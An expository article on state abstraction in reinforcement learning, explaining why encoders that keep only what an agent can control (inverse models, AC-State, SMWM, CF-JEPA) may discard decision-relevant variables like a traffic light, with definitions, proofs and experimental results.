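# When keeping only what an agent can control loses what it must react to

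## What an agent's internal state should keep

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. State abstraction replaces what the agent observes with a smaller internal state, on which it bases its decisions. For a car that drives from camera images, even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of which have no bearing on whether to brake.

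Researchers disagree about which information an agent can do without. One family of methods keeps the parts of the scene that the agent's own actions influence and drops the rest. These methods can remove clouds and passing scenery without anyone labelling them, but they can also remove the colour of a traffic light, which drivers need even though they don't control it. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) open *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* with the example of a vehicle that cannot navigate safely because its internal state lacks the colour of the stoplight.

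### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, an MDP consists of:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A, such as braking or turning;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

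The process is "Markov" if the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier.

A policy π assigns an action to every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards over time and weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The action value Q∗(s, a) is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on:

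Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q∗(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. In each state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q∗. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for (s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state.

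A single camera image is not a state in this sense because it does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, therefore writes the internal state as a function of the whole history of observations and actions. Rakelly and colleagues instead assume that the agent observes the full state s, which an encoder φ, usually a neural network, turns into an internal state z = φ(s). The definitions below use this simpler form.

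z should be small because extra variables make learning and planning harder. In the plainest version of Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with one value for each pair of state and action, and every added variable multiplies the size of the table. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, worked with a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, with five possible passenger locations and four destinations, which makes 500 states. With six actions the table has 3,000 entries, and Q-learning needed about 75,000 steps to converge. Adding a billboard with two possible pictures would double the table without changing the task. The same growth makes planning harder, and Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, present abstraction as a way to moderate it in both learning and planning. Agents that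 learn from images use neural networks instead of tables, but they benefit too. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit learned representations with better sample efficiency, generalization and performance.

An abstraction's content matters as well as its size, because two abstractions of the same size can differ in usefulness. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) gives a small example. An agent moves around a ring of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in cell 1 or 3. Its internal state has room for one yes-or-no fact. If it records whether the cell number is even, the agent can stay on odd cells and move off even ones, which earns the highest possible average reward, 9.5. If it records whether the number is divisible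 by three, the agent cannot tell cell 1 from cell 2, so it leaves cell 1 when it should stay and earns 9.1.

### Four variables on a drive through a town

Three properties of a variable are easy to mistake for one another. A variable is controllable if its future values depend on the agent's actions. It is reward-relevant if present or future reward depends on it. It is decision-relevant if its value changes which action is best or, as Raman and colleagues put it, if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

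| Variable | Controllable | Reward-relevant | Decision-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own speed | yes | yes | yes |
| A traffic light | no | yes | yes |
| A toll that rises with rain, whatever the driver does | no | yes | no |
| A flickering billboard | no | no | no |

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact definition of an uncontrollable, or exogenous, variable. Split the state into two parts, e and x. The part x is exogenous if the transition probabilities factor as

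P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

Neither the action a nor the rest of the state e appears in the term for x′, so the light changes on its own schedule. But x appears in the term for e′, so the light can still affect the agent even though the agent cannot control it. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about its own class of problems, in which exogenous states affect how the system moves even though the agent's actions do not influence them.

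Suppose that at a green light going is worth 8 and braking 5, while at a red light going is worth −50 and braking is still worth 5. The light changes which action is better. A toll of 2 on a dry day and 4 on a wet one lowers the value of both actions equally. At the green light, going and braking are then worth 6 and 3 when it is dry, and 4 and 1 when it rains, so going stays ahead by 3.

Dietterich and colleagues prove this in general. If the reward is a sum of an exogenous part, which depends only on x, and a remainder, then the value of a state is a sum as well:

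V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

No policy can alter V_exo, so any policy that is optimal for the remainder is optimal for the whole problem. This result depends on the toll being unavoidable. If the driver could turn onto a side road without a toll, the toll would matter to the decision at the turning. The agent can ignore what the rain adds to the bill, but it still has to know that the road is wet, because rain lengthens braking distances.

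An unavoidable toll can still slow learning, because it adds variation to the reward that the agent's actions didn't cause. Dietterich and colleagues derive a bound on the number of trial runs needed to estimate a policy's value, and this bound grows in proportion to the variance of the total reward. If the driving reward has variance 1 and an uncorrelated toll has variance 9, the bound is ten times what it would be without the toll. Removing the toll lowers the bound exactly when the toll's variance exceeds −2 times its covariance with the rest of the reward, which is true whenever the two are uncorrelated.

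Other cars do not fit neatly into either value of "controllable" in the table. Liu, Huang and colleagues also use driving as their example in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*. They classify surrounding vehicles as uncontrollable because no action of the driver sets their speed directly, though they add that those vehicles respond when the driver cuts in. Their definition depends only on whether the last action directly affects the variable. Under the stricter definition of Dietterich and colleagues, a car that yields is not exogenous, because its next move depends on e.

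Whether a variable is relevant depends on the circumstances and on what else the agent has kept. In Jong and Stone's taxi example, the passenger's destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is aboard. If the state contains two copies of an important variable, each is irrelevant given the other, but an agent that drops both for that reason loses the variable. Similarly, a queue of stopped cars may make the red light ahead redundant on a busy afternoon, but the agent needs the light when the road is empty at night.

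### When two situations share one internal state

Mapping two different situations to the same internal state, z, is called aliasing. Any abstraction that compresses its input does this to some extent, usually without harm. For example, two frames that differ only in the picture on a billboard can share a z. But if a red light and a green light share a z, the policy has to treat them alike, and further training on z alone cannot separate them.

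Rakelly and colleagues define two standards for an encoder, both of them relative to a given set of reward functions:

- φ is π∗-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies that the optimal policy is the same in s₁ and s₂;
- φ is Q∗-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies that Q∗(s₁, a) = Q∗(s₂, a) for every action a.

Q∗-sufficiency is the stricter standard, because action values determine the best action, but states with the same best action can have different action values. For example, an encoder that drops the toll is π∗-sufficient but not Q∗-sufficient, because a wet day lowers the value of every action without changing which one is best.

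A driver may need more than π∗-sufficiency, because an internal state can keep enough information to express the best policy but too little to learn it. Jong and Stone show this with an example that has four states and two actions. In the first step, action A gives no reward and leads to a state where the final step gives a reward of 3. Action B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the final step gives at most 1. So A is worth 3 in total and B is worth 2. In the final step, the same action is best in both states, so an optimal policy doesn't need to distinguish them. But if the internal state merges them, A and B appear to lead to the same place. Q-learning then settles on B because its immediate reward is higher by 1.

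Merging the variable harmed learning because the earlier action had determined its value, so merging hid that action's effect. But if the toll's level is independent of everything else on the drive, leaving it out shifts the learned values of all actions equally, so their order stays the same. If a state isn't Q∗-sufficient, then, learning may go wrong, but whether it does depends on the variable that was merged or left out.

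Q-learning converges when the encoder is Q∗-sufficient, meaning that it preserves Q∗, and the resulting policy is optimal in the original problem. Walsh, Li and Littman restate this theorem, from their earlier work, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. If the encoder preserves only the best action, Q-learning can converge to a worse policy. However, preserving Q∗ can require keeping more variables. In their small grid world with four variables, it required three, while preserving the best action required one. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, as Rakelly and colleagues stress.

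Exactly equal values are rare in practice, so Abel and colleagues study abstractions that merge states whose values are merely close. Raman and colleagues use a bound from that work, under which the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² if merged states differ by at most ε in every action value. The bound is useful when γ is small, but much less so when γ is close to 1 and the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, but an agent that earns at most 1 per step can't collect more than 100 in total discounted reward.

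### Inverse and forward models

None of these definitions provides a way to train an encoder, because Q∗ is unknown until the agent has solved the task. Many methods therefore train the encoder on a prediction problem that doesn't require knowing Q∗.

An inverse model is a network that uses the internal states before and after an action to predict which action the agent took. Training it together with the encoder favours features that the agent's actions affect. Rakelly and colleagues prove that the resulting state can fail even π∗-sufficiency, meaning that it can lack information needed to choose the optimal action.

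A forward model predicts the next internal state from the current one and the action. An internal state trained this way tends to keep whatever is predictable, which may include the traffic light and, if the pictures change in a regular cycle, the billboard. A world model is a learned model of how the environment changes, which the agent uses to plan or to train a policy on simulated experience.

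### Two possible errors and four answers

An encoder that drops a decision-relevant variable limits how well any policy built on z can perform. If it instead keeps a distractor, a feature with no bearing on which action is best, the best policy is still possible but harder to find. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) notes that distractors hurt both the learning of the representation and the optimization of the policy. A distractor that varies with the agent's behaviour can be hard to recognize, because it may seem useful for an inverse or a forward model even though no action affects it. Other distractors, such as the car radio, are controllable, and a source of noise that the agent can switch on causes the noisy-TV problem.

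There are four main answers to the question of what to keep.

One proposal is to keep only what the agent can control. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a recent world model for control from images, splits the state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part and uses only the controllable part for control. It learns without reward data and defines a distractor as a signal that follows its own dynamics and that no action can change. By that definition, a traffic light is a distractor. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) narrows the selection further, counting information as useful only if it is both controllable and relevant to reward.

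An agent's internal state should keep what predicts reward. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) builds on bisimulation, a relation that treats two states as equivalent when they yield the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. The paper criticizes Dreamer-style world models, which learn by reconstructing what the agent observes, for having an incentive to "remember everything".

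One answer is to keep everything that is predictable. An engineer can do this by training a forward model, without knowing the task in advance. The state then keeps the light, but also every distractor with a regular pattern. Kim objects to the general idea that a state is better the more it preserves, and argues that a state should fit its task.

An agent's internal state should keep what the agent can control separate from what it can't, and the agent should use both. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the internal state into four groups by controllability and reward relevance. It feeds the action only to the controllable groups and predicts the reward only from the reward-relevant ones. Liu and colleagues use the same two axes and train the policy on everything reward-relevant, controllable or not. They reject Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the policy needs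 only the variables that are both controllable and reward-relevant, arguing that a driver has to adapt to the weather and to other cars.

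## The case for keeping only what the agent can influence

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used an inverse model to find features of a video game that leave out irrelevant movement. They needed these features for a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. A bonus computed from raw pixels would depend on details such as leaves moving in a breeze, which are very hard to predict and make no difference to the agent.

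They sort everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups:

- things that the agent can control;
- things that it cannot control but that can affect it, such as another driver's vehicle;
- things that it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as the leaves.

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" argues that good features should cover what the agent can control and what can affect the agent, such as another driver's vehicle, and leave out everything else, such as moving leaves. To learn such features, an encoder turns the game frames before and after an action into 288 numbers each. An inverse model uses both sets of numbers to give a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the two networks together to raise the probability of the action the agent took. The position of a leaf doesn't help with this, so the encoder has "no incentive"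 to represent it. The same reasoning gives less support for keeping another driver's vehicle, because an agent can often tell which way it steered without looking at other traffic.

### Why train without rewards

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, turned the idea into AC-State, a method with a proof. They wanted an internal state that an agent can learn before it is given a task. Agents that learn from reward alone need many trials when rewards are rare, and they learn nothing when there are none. An agent that knows how its actions change its situation can instead plan a route to any state it can reach. It can use the same internal state for any destination someone chooses later.

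The other argument is that a network that predicts future images of a video game has to spend most of its capacity on the graphics, while the engine, which turns the player's input into the next state of the game, is much easier to model. Graphics and sound take up nearly all of a game's storage. When the 1993 game *Link's Awakening* was rereleased in 2019 with similar gameplay and new graphics, its size grew from 8 MB to 5.8 GB, a factor of 725.

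Some earlier methods also produce a state free of distractors, but they first have to learn a model of the distractors. Lamb and colleagues put the Denoised MDPs of Wang and colleagues in this group. AC-State predicts only actions, not images, so it never needs to model the distractors.

### What counts as influence

AC-State assumes that the world has two parts, s and e, whose transition probabilities factor as

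P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(e′ | e)

Here e is the exogenous part of the state, which Dietterich and colleagues call x. They allow it to influence the rest of the state, but Lamb and colleagues, whose factor for s′ does not include e, don't. Anything that can obstruct the agent therefore belongs to s, even if the agent cannot influence it.

For a robot arm, s includes an object on the table that the arm can move and an obstacle that blocks the arm. Lamb and colleagues illustrate e with a divided freeway, where cars beyond the divider cannot interact with the agent. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, would still assign a different internal state to every arrangement of those cars. AC-State should give all of these arrangements the same state. By the same definition, a car on the agent's own side that could block the agent is part of s.

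Training an encoder to predict actions can make it keep information about an obstacle. Suppose a robot stands in front of a gate that is open in half of the recorded data, and it drives forward or waits with equal probability. If the gate is open, the robot's movement reveals which action it took. If the gate is shut, the robot stays where it is either way, so each action is equally likely. An encoder that drops the gate can't distinguish these cases when the robot hasn't moved, so its best prediction is a 2/3 probability that the robot waited. Its average loss is then 0.48, compared with 0.35 for an encoder that keeps the gate, so training favours keeping it.

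### Predicting the first action of a path

AC-State learns its encoder φ in five steps:

1. The agent acts at random and records the images and its actions.
2. The training program picks a random time t and a random gap k, between 1 and a maximum K.
3. The encoder maps the image at time t and the image at time t + k to internal states.
4. A classifier receives both states and k, and predicts a_t, the first action on the path between them. The loss is −log P(a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+k}), k), where o is an image.
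5. An additional loss, the information bottleneck, penalizes the encoder for passing on more information than the prediction needs.

Without the bottleneck, an encoder could copy the whole image and predict the actions just as well while removing nothing. Lamb and colleagues add random noise to the encoder's output and then round it to one entry in a limited list of codes, which gives the agent a finite set of internal states. The agent can count how often each action leads from one state to another, and then find routes with a standard shortest-path algorithm.

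The gap k has to be longer than one step because training on single steps can leave distant situations merged. In an example adapted from Lamb and colleagues, an agent on a ring of six positions can step forward, step back or stay. Suppose the encoder merges opposite positions (1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6). The current position and its two neighbours still have different internal states, so a one-step inverse model identifies every action without error, and nothing in its training would separate the merged positions.

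In two steps from position 1, the agent can reach position 3 only if it first steps forward, and position 6 only if it first stays or steps back. An encoder that merges 3 with 6 therefore makes the first action harder to predict, which raises the loss.

### The proof and its assumptions

Lamb and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers s exactly, given unlimited data and several assumptions. They first show that e doesn't help with the prediction. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent took action a on the way from one image to another is proportional to

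π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(e′ | e)

where π is the policy that collected the data. The last factor is the same for every action, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The rest of the proof shows that merging any two values of s makes some prediction worse, as on the ring. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the fewest states is therefore the one that keeps s and nothing else.

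The proof relies on these assumptions about the world and the data:

- s has a finite number of values, and each action has a certain outcome;
- the agent can get from any value of s to any other in at most D steps, which is called the diameter;
- the policy that collects the data tries every action in every s, and ignores e.

The first assumption rules out continuous control and makes problems with many joints or objects impractical. It also excludes most traffic, because a car in the agent's lane is part of s, but its driver may or may not brake, so the outcome of the agent's action is uncertain. AC-State can still run in such settings, but the proof doesn't cover them. The limit on path length excludes irreversible events, such as a robot getting permanently stuck.

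Random actions satisfy the third assumption automatically, but recorded human driving usually doesn't, because people react to what they see. If the policy depends on e, the first factor becomes π(a | s, e) and e helps with the prediction, which is one way a distractor can be kept.

Recovering s also does not guarantee that the agent has everything a task requires. Lamb and colleagues state that s is enough for optimal behaviour if the reward does not depend on e. This condition would fail if a traffic light never blocked the car but determined the fine for driving past it.

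### Tests of AC-State, and a correction

The main experiment used a real robot arm that moved between nine positions on a 3 × 3 grid. A camera took 14,000 images over six hours of random movement. The background contained a television playing a video, flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp, four drinking-bird toys and sometimes people. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate network to recover the arm's true position from each method's internal state. They also measured how much the learned transitions between states differed from the real ones.

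| Method | Accuracy for the arm's position | Error in the learned transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Model that predicts the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to tell matching pairs of images from mismatched ones, did little better than the two methods that predict pixels. The one-step inverse model ignored the television but merged the three positions in the middle row of the grid, as the theory predicted. When Lamb and colleagues trained a network to redraw the scene from AC-State's internal state, the arm appeared in the right place and the television was blank.

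Another test of AC-State used nine mazes shown side by side, each with its own agent. The learner controlled only one of these agents. After 3,000 samples, AC-State had recovered that agent's position almost perfectly and ignored the other eight. In a harder version, a third of the actions sent the agent back to its starting point, so random exploration rarely got far. An agent that used AC-State to plan its exploration visited all 68 states within 25,000 steps. It visited only 20 when it used either the autoencoder or contrastive learning instead, and 25 when it used a model that predicts images.

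These are strong results for recovering s, but they don't show that s is enough for a given task. No experiment attached a reward to the television or to the other agents, so removing them could only help. Lamb and colleagues leave it to future work to use these states for learning from rewards when distractors are present.

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found two errors in the theory. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that gaps of up to D steps are enough. Their proof compares two states through a third state, from which the agent can reach either one in the same number of steps, but that number can exceed D. Levine and colleagues give a four-state example with D = 3 in which the agent needs four steps, so AC-State with gaps of up to three merges two states that it should keep apart. They prove that if such a third state exists, gaps of up to 2D²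 + D steps are always enough, or 21 steps when D = 3.

Such a state may not exist if the world is periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps. AC-State can then fail no matter how long the gaps are. The corrected method, ACDF, extends the gaps and adds a forward model. Levine and colleagues prove that any encoder that minimizes the combined loss correctly captures the controllable dynamics.

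### Inverse models inside world models

Versions from 2026 also combine an inverse model with a forward model, but for a different reason. They start from a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of world model that predicts the next internal state instead of the next image. This avoids wasting capacity on pixels, but it allows a trivial solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same constant and the forward model predicts that constant perfectly.

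LeWorldModel, or LeWM, which Maes and colleagues introduced in 2026, prevents collapse with a loss called SIGReg. This spreads the internal states out until their distribution resembles a bell curve with equal width in every direction. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, replace SIGReg with action prediction. The loss for their model, SMWM, is

L = L_fwd + λ · L_inv

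L_fwd is the squared error in predicting the next internal state, and L_inv is the squared error in predicting the action from the states before and after it. The weight λ sets the balance between them. If the encoder gave every image the same internal state, the inverse model could do no better than predict the average action. To reduce L_inv further, the encoder has to keep some information about what the action changed.

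Ivashkov and colleagues rely on experiments to support their model and do not claim the guarantees of AC-State. The proof of those guarantees doesn't apply because their model uses continuous states and actions, predicts over a single step and doesn't limit the number of internal states.

In the simplest of these, a coloured dot moves on a white 64-by-64-pixel canvas, and each action shifts it along two axes. The internal state consists of 64 numbers, but after training nearly all of its variation lies along two directions, which correspond to the dot's horizontal and vertical position. When Ivashkov and colleagues set λ to zero, the state collapsed to a single point.

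When a second dot was added that moved at random, unaffected by any action, the internal state still varied along only two directions and did not represent that dot. With two separately controlled dots, it varied along four. With two separately controlled dots, a pair that moved together, and a random dot, it varied along six, again matching the number of controllable directions.

Leaving out the random dot doesn't raise L_inv, because the dot's position doesn't help identify the action. Including it would raise L_fwd, because its next position is unpredictable. A forward model can learn to predict a distractor that follows a regular cycle, so including one would raise L_fwd much less. The dot test therefore doesn't show what happens to regular distractors.

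A test with a triangle shows that the state depends on the available actions as well as on the scene. The triangle always moves and turns the same way, but Ivashkov and colleagues vary which of these changes count as the agent's actions. After training, they freeze the encoder and train another network to redraw the image from the internal state. When the agent controls both position and rotation, the redrawn triangle is sharp and correctly oriented. When it controls only position, the network draws a round blur in the right place, because the state lacks the rotation. When it controls nothing, the state collapses.

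Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that a later task may need some of what this process discards, but they consider the bias "a feature rather than a bug".

### Planning with SMWM

A state that discards so much is useful only if an agent can still act on it. Ivashkov and colleagues test this by giving the agent an image of a goal instead of a reward. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions and uses the forward model to predict where each one leads. It keeps the 30 sequences that end closest to the goal's internal state, samples new ones around them, and repeats this 30 times. The agent then carries out the best sequence.

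There were four tasks:

- TwoRoom, in which a point moves from one room to another through a doorway;
- Reacher, in which an arm with two joints takes up a given position;
- Push-T, in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into place;
- Cube, in which a robot gripper moves a cube on a table.

SMWM succeeded in 84% of trials on Cube, compared with 59% for the same network trained with SIGReg instead of the inverse loss. The two did about equally well on the other three tasks. Only the goal image changes between trials, so one trained model can serve many goals in the same environment, as supporters of this approach claim.

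However, the size of the advantage depends on which LeWM results SMWM is compared with. LeWM's published success rate on Cube is 74%, not 59%, and on Reacher it is 86%, well above SMWM's 66%. One difference is that Ivashkov and colleagues had every model predict from only the current internal state, while LeWM uses a history length of three on Push-T and Cube.

SMWM also uses some feedback from the task. Its training data contained no rewards, but Ivashkov and colleagues chose λ by comparing planning success at different settings, which required knowing what counted as success. The best λ ranged from 0.1 on TwoRoom to 30 on Push-T, and with λ = 0.1 planning on Reacher was close to random.

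Results on Push-T also suggest that a one-step inverse loss preserves information about the agent better than information about the objects it moves. Ivashkov and colleagues trained small networks to predict physical quantities from each model's internal state and scored them with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. SMWM scored 0.99 for the disc's position but 0.88 for the orientation of the block, which the disc can change only by pushing it. SIGReg scored 0.99 for the block's orientation.

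Other work combines action prediction with other training signals. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) adds an inverse model, which predicts actions, to LeWM during training and removes it before planning. The inverse model makes up less than 1% of the parameters. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses action prediction and also trains the internal state to match measured physical quantities. This improved planning on four tasks compared with action prediction alone, which suggests that action prediction had left out useful information or represented it poorly.

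### Keeping the distractors in a separate part

SMWM uses a single internal state for everything, so any distractor that enters it also affects planning. *CF-JEPA* instead splits its 192-number state into a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64. One forward model predicts the controllable part from its current value and the action, while another predicts the uncontrollable part without the action.

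An inverse model then predicts the action from the controllable part, as in SMWM. A second network learns to predict the action from the uncontrollable part, but its loss is adversarial: the encoder receives the reversed training signal and learns to make those predictions worse. This pushes information about the agent's actions out of the uncontrollable part. The model also keeps SIGReg to prevent collapse. To plan, it compares only the controllable parts of the predicted state and the goal.

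The next table gives success rates without distractors and with two. The LeWM and SMWM figures without distractors come from their original papers. For the tests with distractors, all three models trained on images that contained distractors.

| Task | Distractors | LeWM | SMWM | *CF-JEPA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | none | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reacher | two | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | none | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
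| Push-T | two | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube | none | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Cube | two | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | none | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom | two | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Adding two moving rectangles to the image made LeWM fail on Reacher and Push-T. The two models trained with an inverse loss, which has them predict actions, still did well on three of the four tasks. Their results there were about equal, so most of the robustness seems to come from predicting actions rather than from dividing the state. Dividing the state did help a lot on Reacher, where the arm is thin and fills little of the image. SMWM's state collapsed and its success rate fell to 0.10, while the model with a divided state reached 0.48.

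The division also helped when there were many more distractors. With 64 distractors on Push-T, SMWM succeeded in 27% of trials and *CF-JEPA* in 57%. With 32 on TwoRoom, the success rates were 46% and 82%.

This robustness comes with worse performance on clean images, where LeWM leads by 0.25 on Reacher and 0.18 on Push-T. *CF-JEPA* attributes the gap to the inverse loss, which SMWM also uses, because the state has to encode the agent's dynamics as well as predict the future.

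Dividing the state may itself hurt performance. On Push-T, the model scored 0.87 with distractors and 0.78 without them. The proposed explanation is that SIGReg fills both parts of the state whatever the scene contains. If the scene has nothing uncontrollable in it, some useful information ends up in the uncontrollable part, which the planner ignores. In support of this, the block's position and angle were easier to read from the controllable part after training with distractors.

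Two features of the tests limit what they can show about driving and other tasks where the agent must react to its surroundings. The distractors were plain rectangles that moved along the edges of the image, placed so that they never covered the task. They also had no effect on the arm, the block or the goal, so ignoring them was always right. The model assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, which was true in these tests but is false when, for example, a person works next to the robot.

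Cube is also a weak test of perception. Its actions specify where a built-in controller should move the gripper, so the planner needs the goal but not the arm's current position. Success stayed the same when the scene was completely hidden or the camera pointed away from the robot. SMWM had its largest advantage over SIGReg on Cube, and that advantage may reflect how well the model encodes goals more than how well it perceives the scene.

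To test perception directly, *CF-JEPA* adds a simulated task in which a robot moves a cube it already holds, using commands to its individual joints. The agent has to infer the arm's position from the image. With 16 distractors and a tolerance of 6 cm, success rates were 0.83 for the divided state, 0.79 for SMWM and 0.55 for LeWM. With a tolerance of 2 cm, they fell to 0.35, 0.22 and 0.21. The divided state's lead over SMWM was larger at the stricter tolerance, but its results also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over three runs.

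## Why action prediction can drop a traffic light

In the tests described so far, ignoring what the agent could not influence never did any harm. A traffic light is a harder case, because no action changes it and yet the best action depends on it. Rakelly and colleagues asked whether a state learned by predicting actions has to contain such a variable. They write the objective of an inverse model as

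J_inv = I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t)

Here A_t is the action at time t, and Z_t and Z_{t+k} are the internal states at that time and k steps later. The mutual information I is how much seeing the later state reduces uncertainty about the action, measured as entropy. It equals the entropy of the action given the current state, minus its entropy given both states. If the recorded agent acted uniformly at random, the current state gives no information about its action, so the first entropy is the same for every encoder. Maximizing J_inv then means minimizing the second entropy, which is what training an inverse model does.

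### A crossing in numbers

Suppose a car faces a new crossing at every step. The light is red or green with probability 1/2 each. The reward for going is +1 on green and −10 on red, and the reward for stopping is 0.

A driver who can see the light drives on green and stops on red, which earns an average of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5 per step. An agent whose internal state lacks the light has to treat both colours alike. Driving every time would average 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−10) = −4.5 per step, so the agent always stops and earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss of 0.5 per step adds up to 50.

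An inverse model can identify the action with certainty from the car's position before and after it. Going moves the car to the far side and stopping leaves it where it is, whatever the colour of the light. An encoder that keeps only the position therefore reaches the maximum of J_inv, which is ln 2 (about 0.69), as does an encoder that also keeps the colour.

These two encoders do equally well on J_inv, but the colour adds one bit to the internal state without improving the prediction. With an information bottleneck like the one in AC-State, the encoder that leaves out the colour therefore has the lowest total loss. Predicting over longer gaps doesn't help. The light changes in the same way whatever the car does, so its term cancels from the prediction at every gap, as the television's did in the robot-arm experiment.

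If the light is green 95% of the time, going without looking averages 0.95 − 0.05 · 10 = 0.45 per step, which is better than stopping, so the agent drives through every red light. A driver who sees the light would average 0.95. The shortfall is again 0.5 per step, but running red lights is far more dangerous than never moving.

### Proposition 3

Rakelly and colleagues prove the general result in Proposition 3, which states that J_inv is not sufficient for all reward functions. They count an objective as sufficient only if every encoder that maximizes it is sufficient, so one insufficient maximizer is enough for the proof. With random actions, an encoder that keeps everything also maximizes J_inv. The proposition therefore shows that action prediction can drop a variable needed for decisions, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

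Their counterexample is a small deterministic MDP. Action a₀ leads to the reward in state s₀, and action a₁ leads to it in state s₁. The encoder merges s₀ and s₁, so the agent has to choose the same action in both and is right in only one of them. Value iteration, a standard method for computing the best policy, achieves a return of 0.5 with the merged state and 1.0 with the original states.

The merged state still maximizes J_inv because a₀ and a₁ never lead from it to the same next state, so the inverse model can always predict which action the agent took. More data or a larger network would not remove the problem, since the analysis already assumes that the data cover every state and that the models fit the data perfectly.

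Training the state to predict the reward as well does not necessarily fix this. Rakelly and colleagues add the term I(R_t; Z_t), which measures how much information the internal state contains about the current reward. The same encoder still maximizes the new objective if s₀ and s₁ give the same reward while the agent is in them and differ only in what comes next.

The crossing works the same way if the reward belongs to states, as it does in their definitions:

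| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a red light | 0 |
| Waiting at a green light | 0 |
| Has crossed on green | +1 |
| Has crossed on red | −10 |

To predict the current reward, the encoder must separate the two states after the crossing but can merge the two before it. The agent then recognizes a red light only after driving through it.

Predicting the reward from both the state and the action would fix this version, because going earns a different reward at red than at green. But if the fine arrived ten steps later, predicting the immediate reward would not help, because each action would earn the same immediate reward at either light.

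### The catcher experiment

Rakelly and colleagues used a simple video game, *catcher*, to test whether the problem arises with images and neural networks. The agent moves a paddle left and right to catch a piece of fruit that falls from the top of the screen. It receives a positive reward for a catch and a negative one for a miss, and the episode ends after one piece of fruit. The fruit is like the traffic light because no action moves it, and the paddle responds to commands the same way wherever the fruit is.

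The experiment had five steps:

1. An agent that acted uniformly at random recorded 50,000 transitions. In such a simple game this covers all the states, including some accidental catches.
2. Rakelly and colleagues trained an encoder to turn each 64-by-64-pixel image into 256 numbers, from which an inverse model predicted the action between consecutive images.
3. They added an information bottleneck and set its strength so that action prediction remained as good as without it.
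4. They froze the encoder and trained an agent on its output with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using five random seeds.
5. They trained a decoder to read the position of the fruit from the internal state.

Freezing the encoder ensures that the result depends on action prediction alone. Otherwise, training on the reward could change the encoder so that it recovers information about the fruit.

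The agents with the inverse-model state learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return, and the decoder made large errors in the fruit's position. Agents using an encoder trained with a forward model performed well in the same game. Rakelly and colleagues plot these results as curves without listing final values, so we can tell which encoder did better but not by exactly how much.

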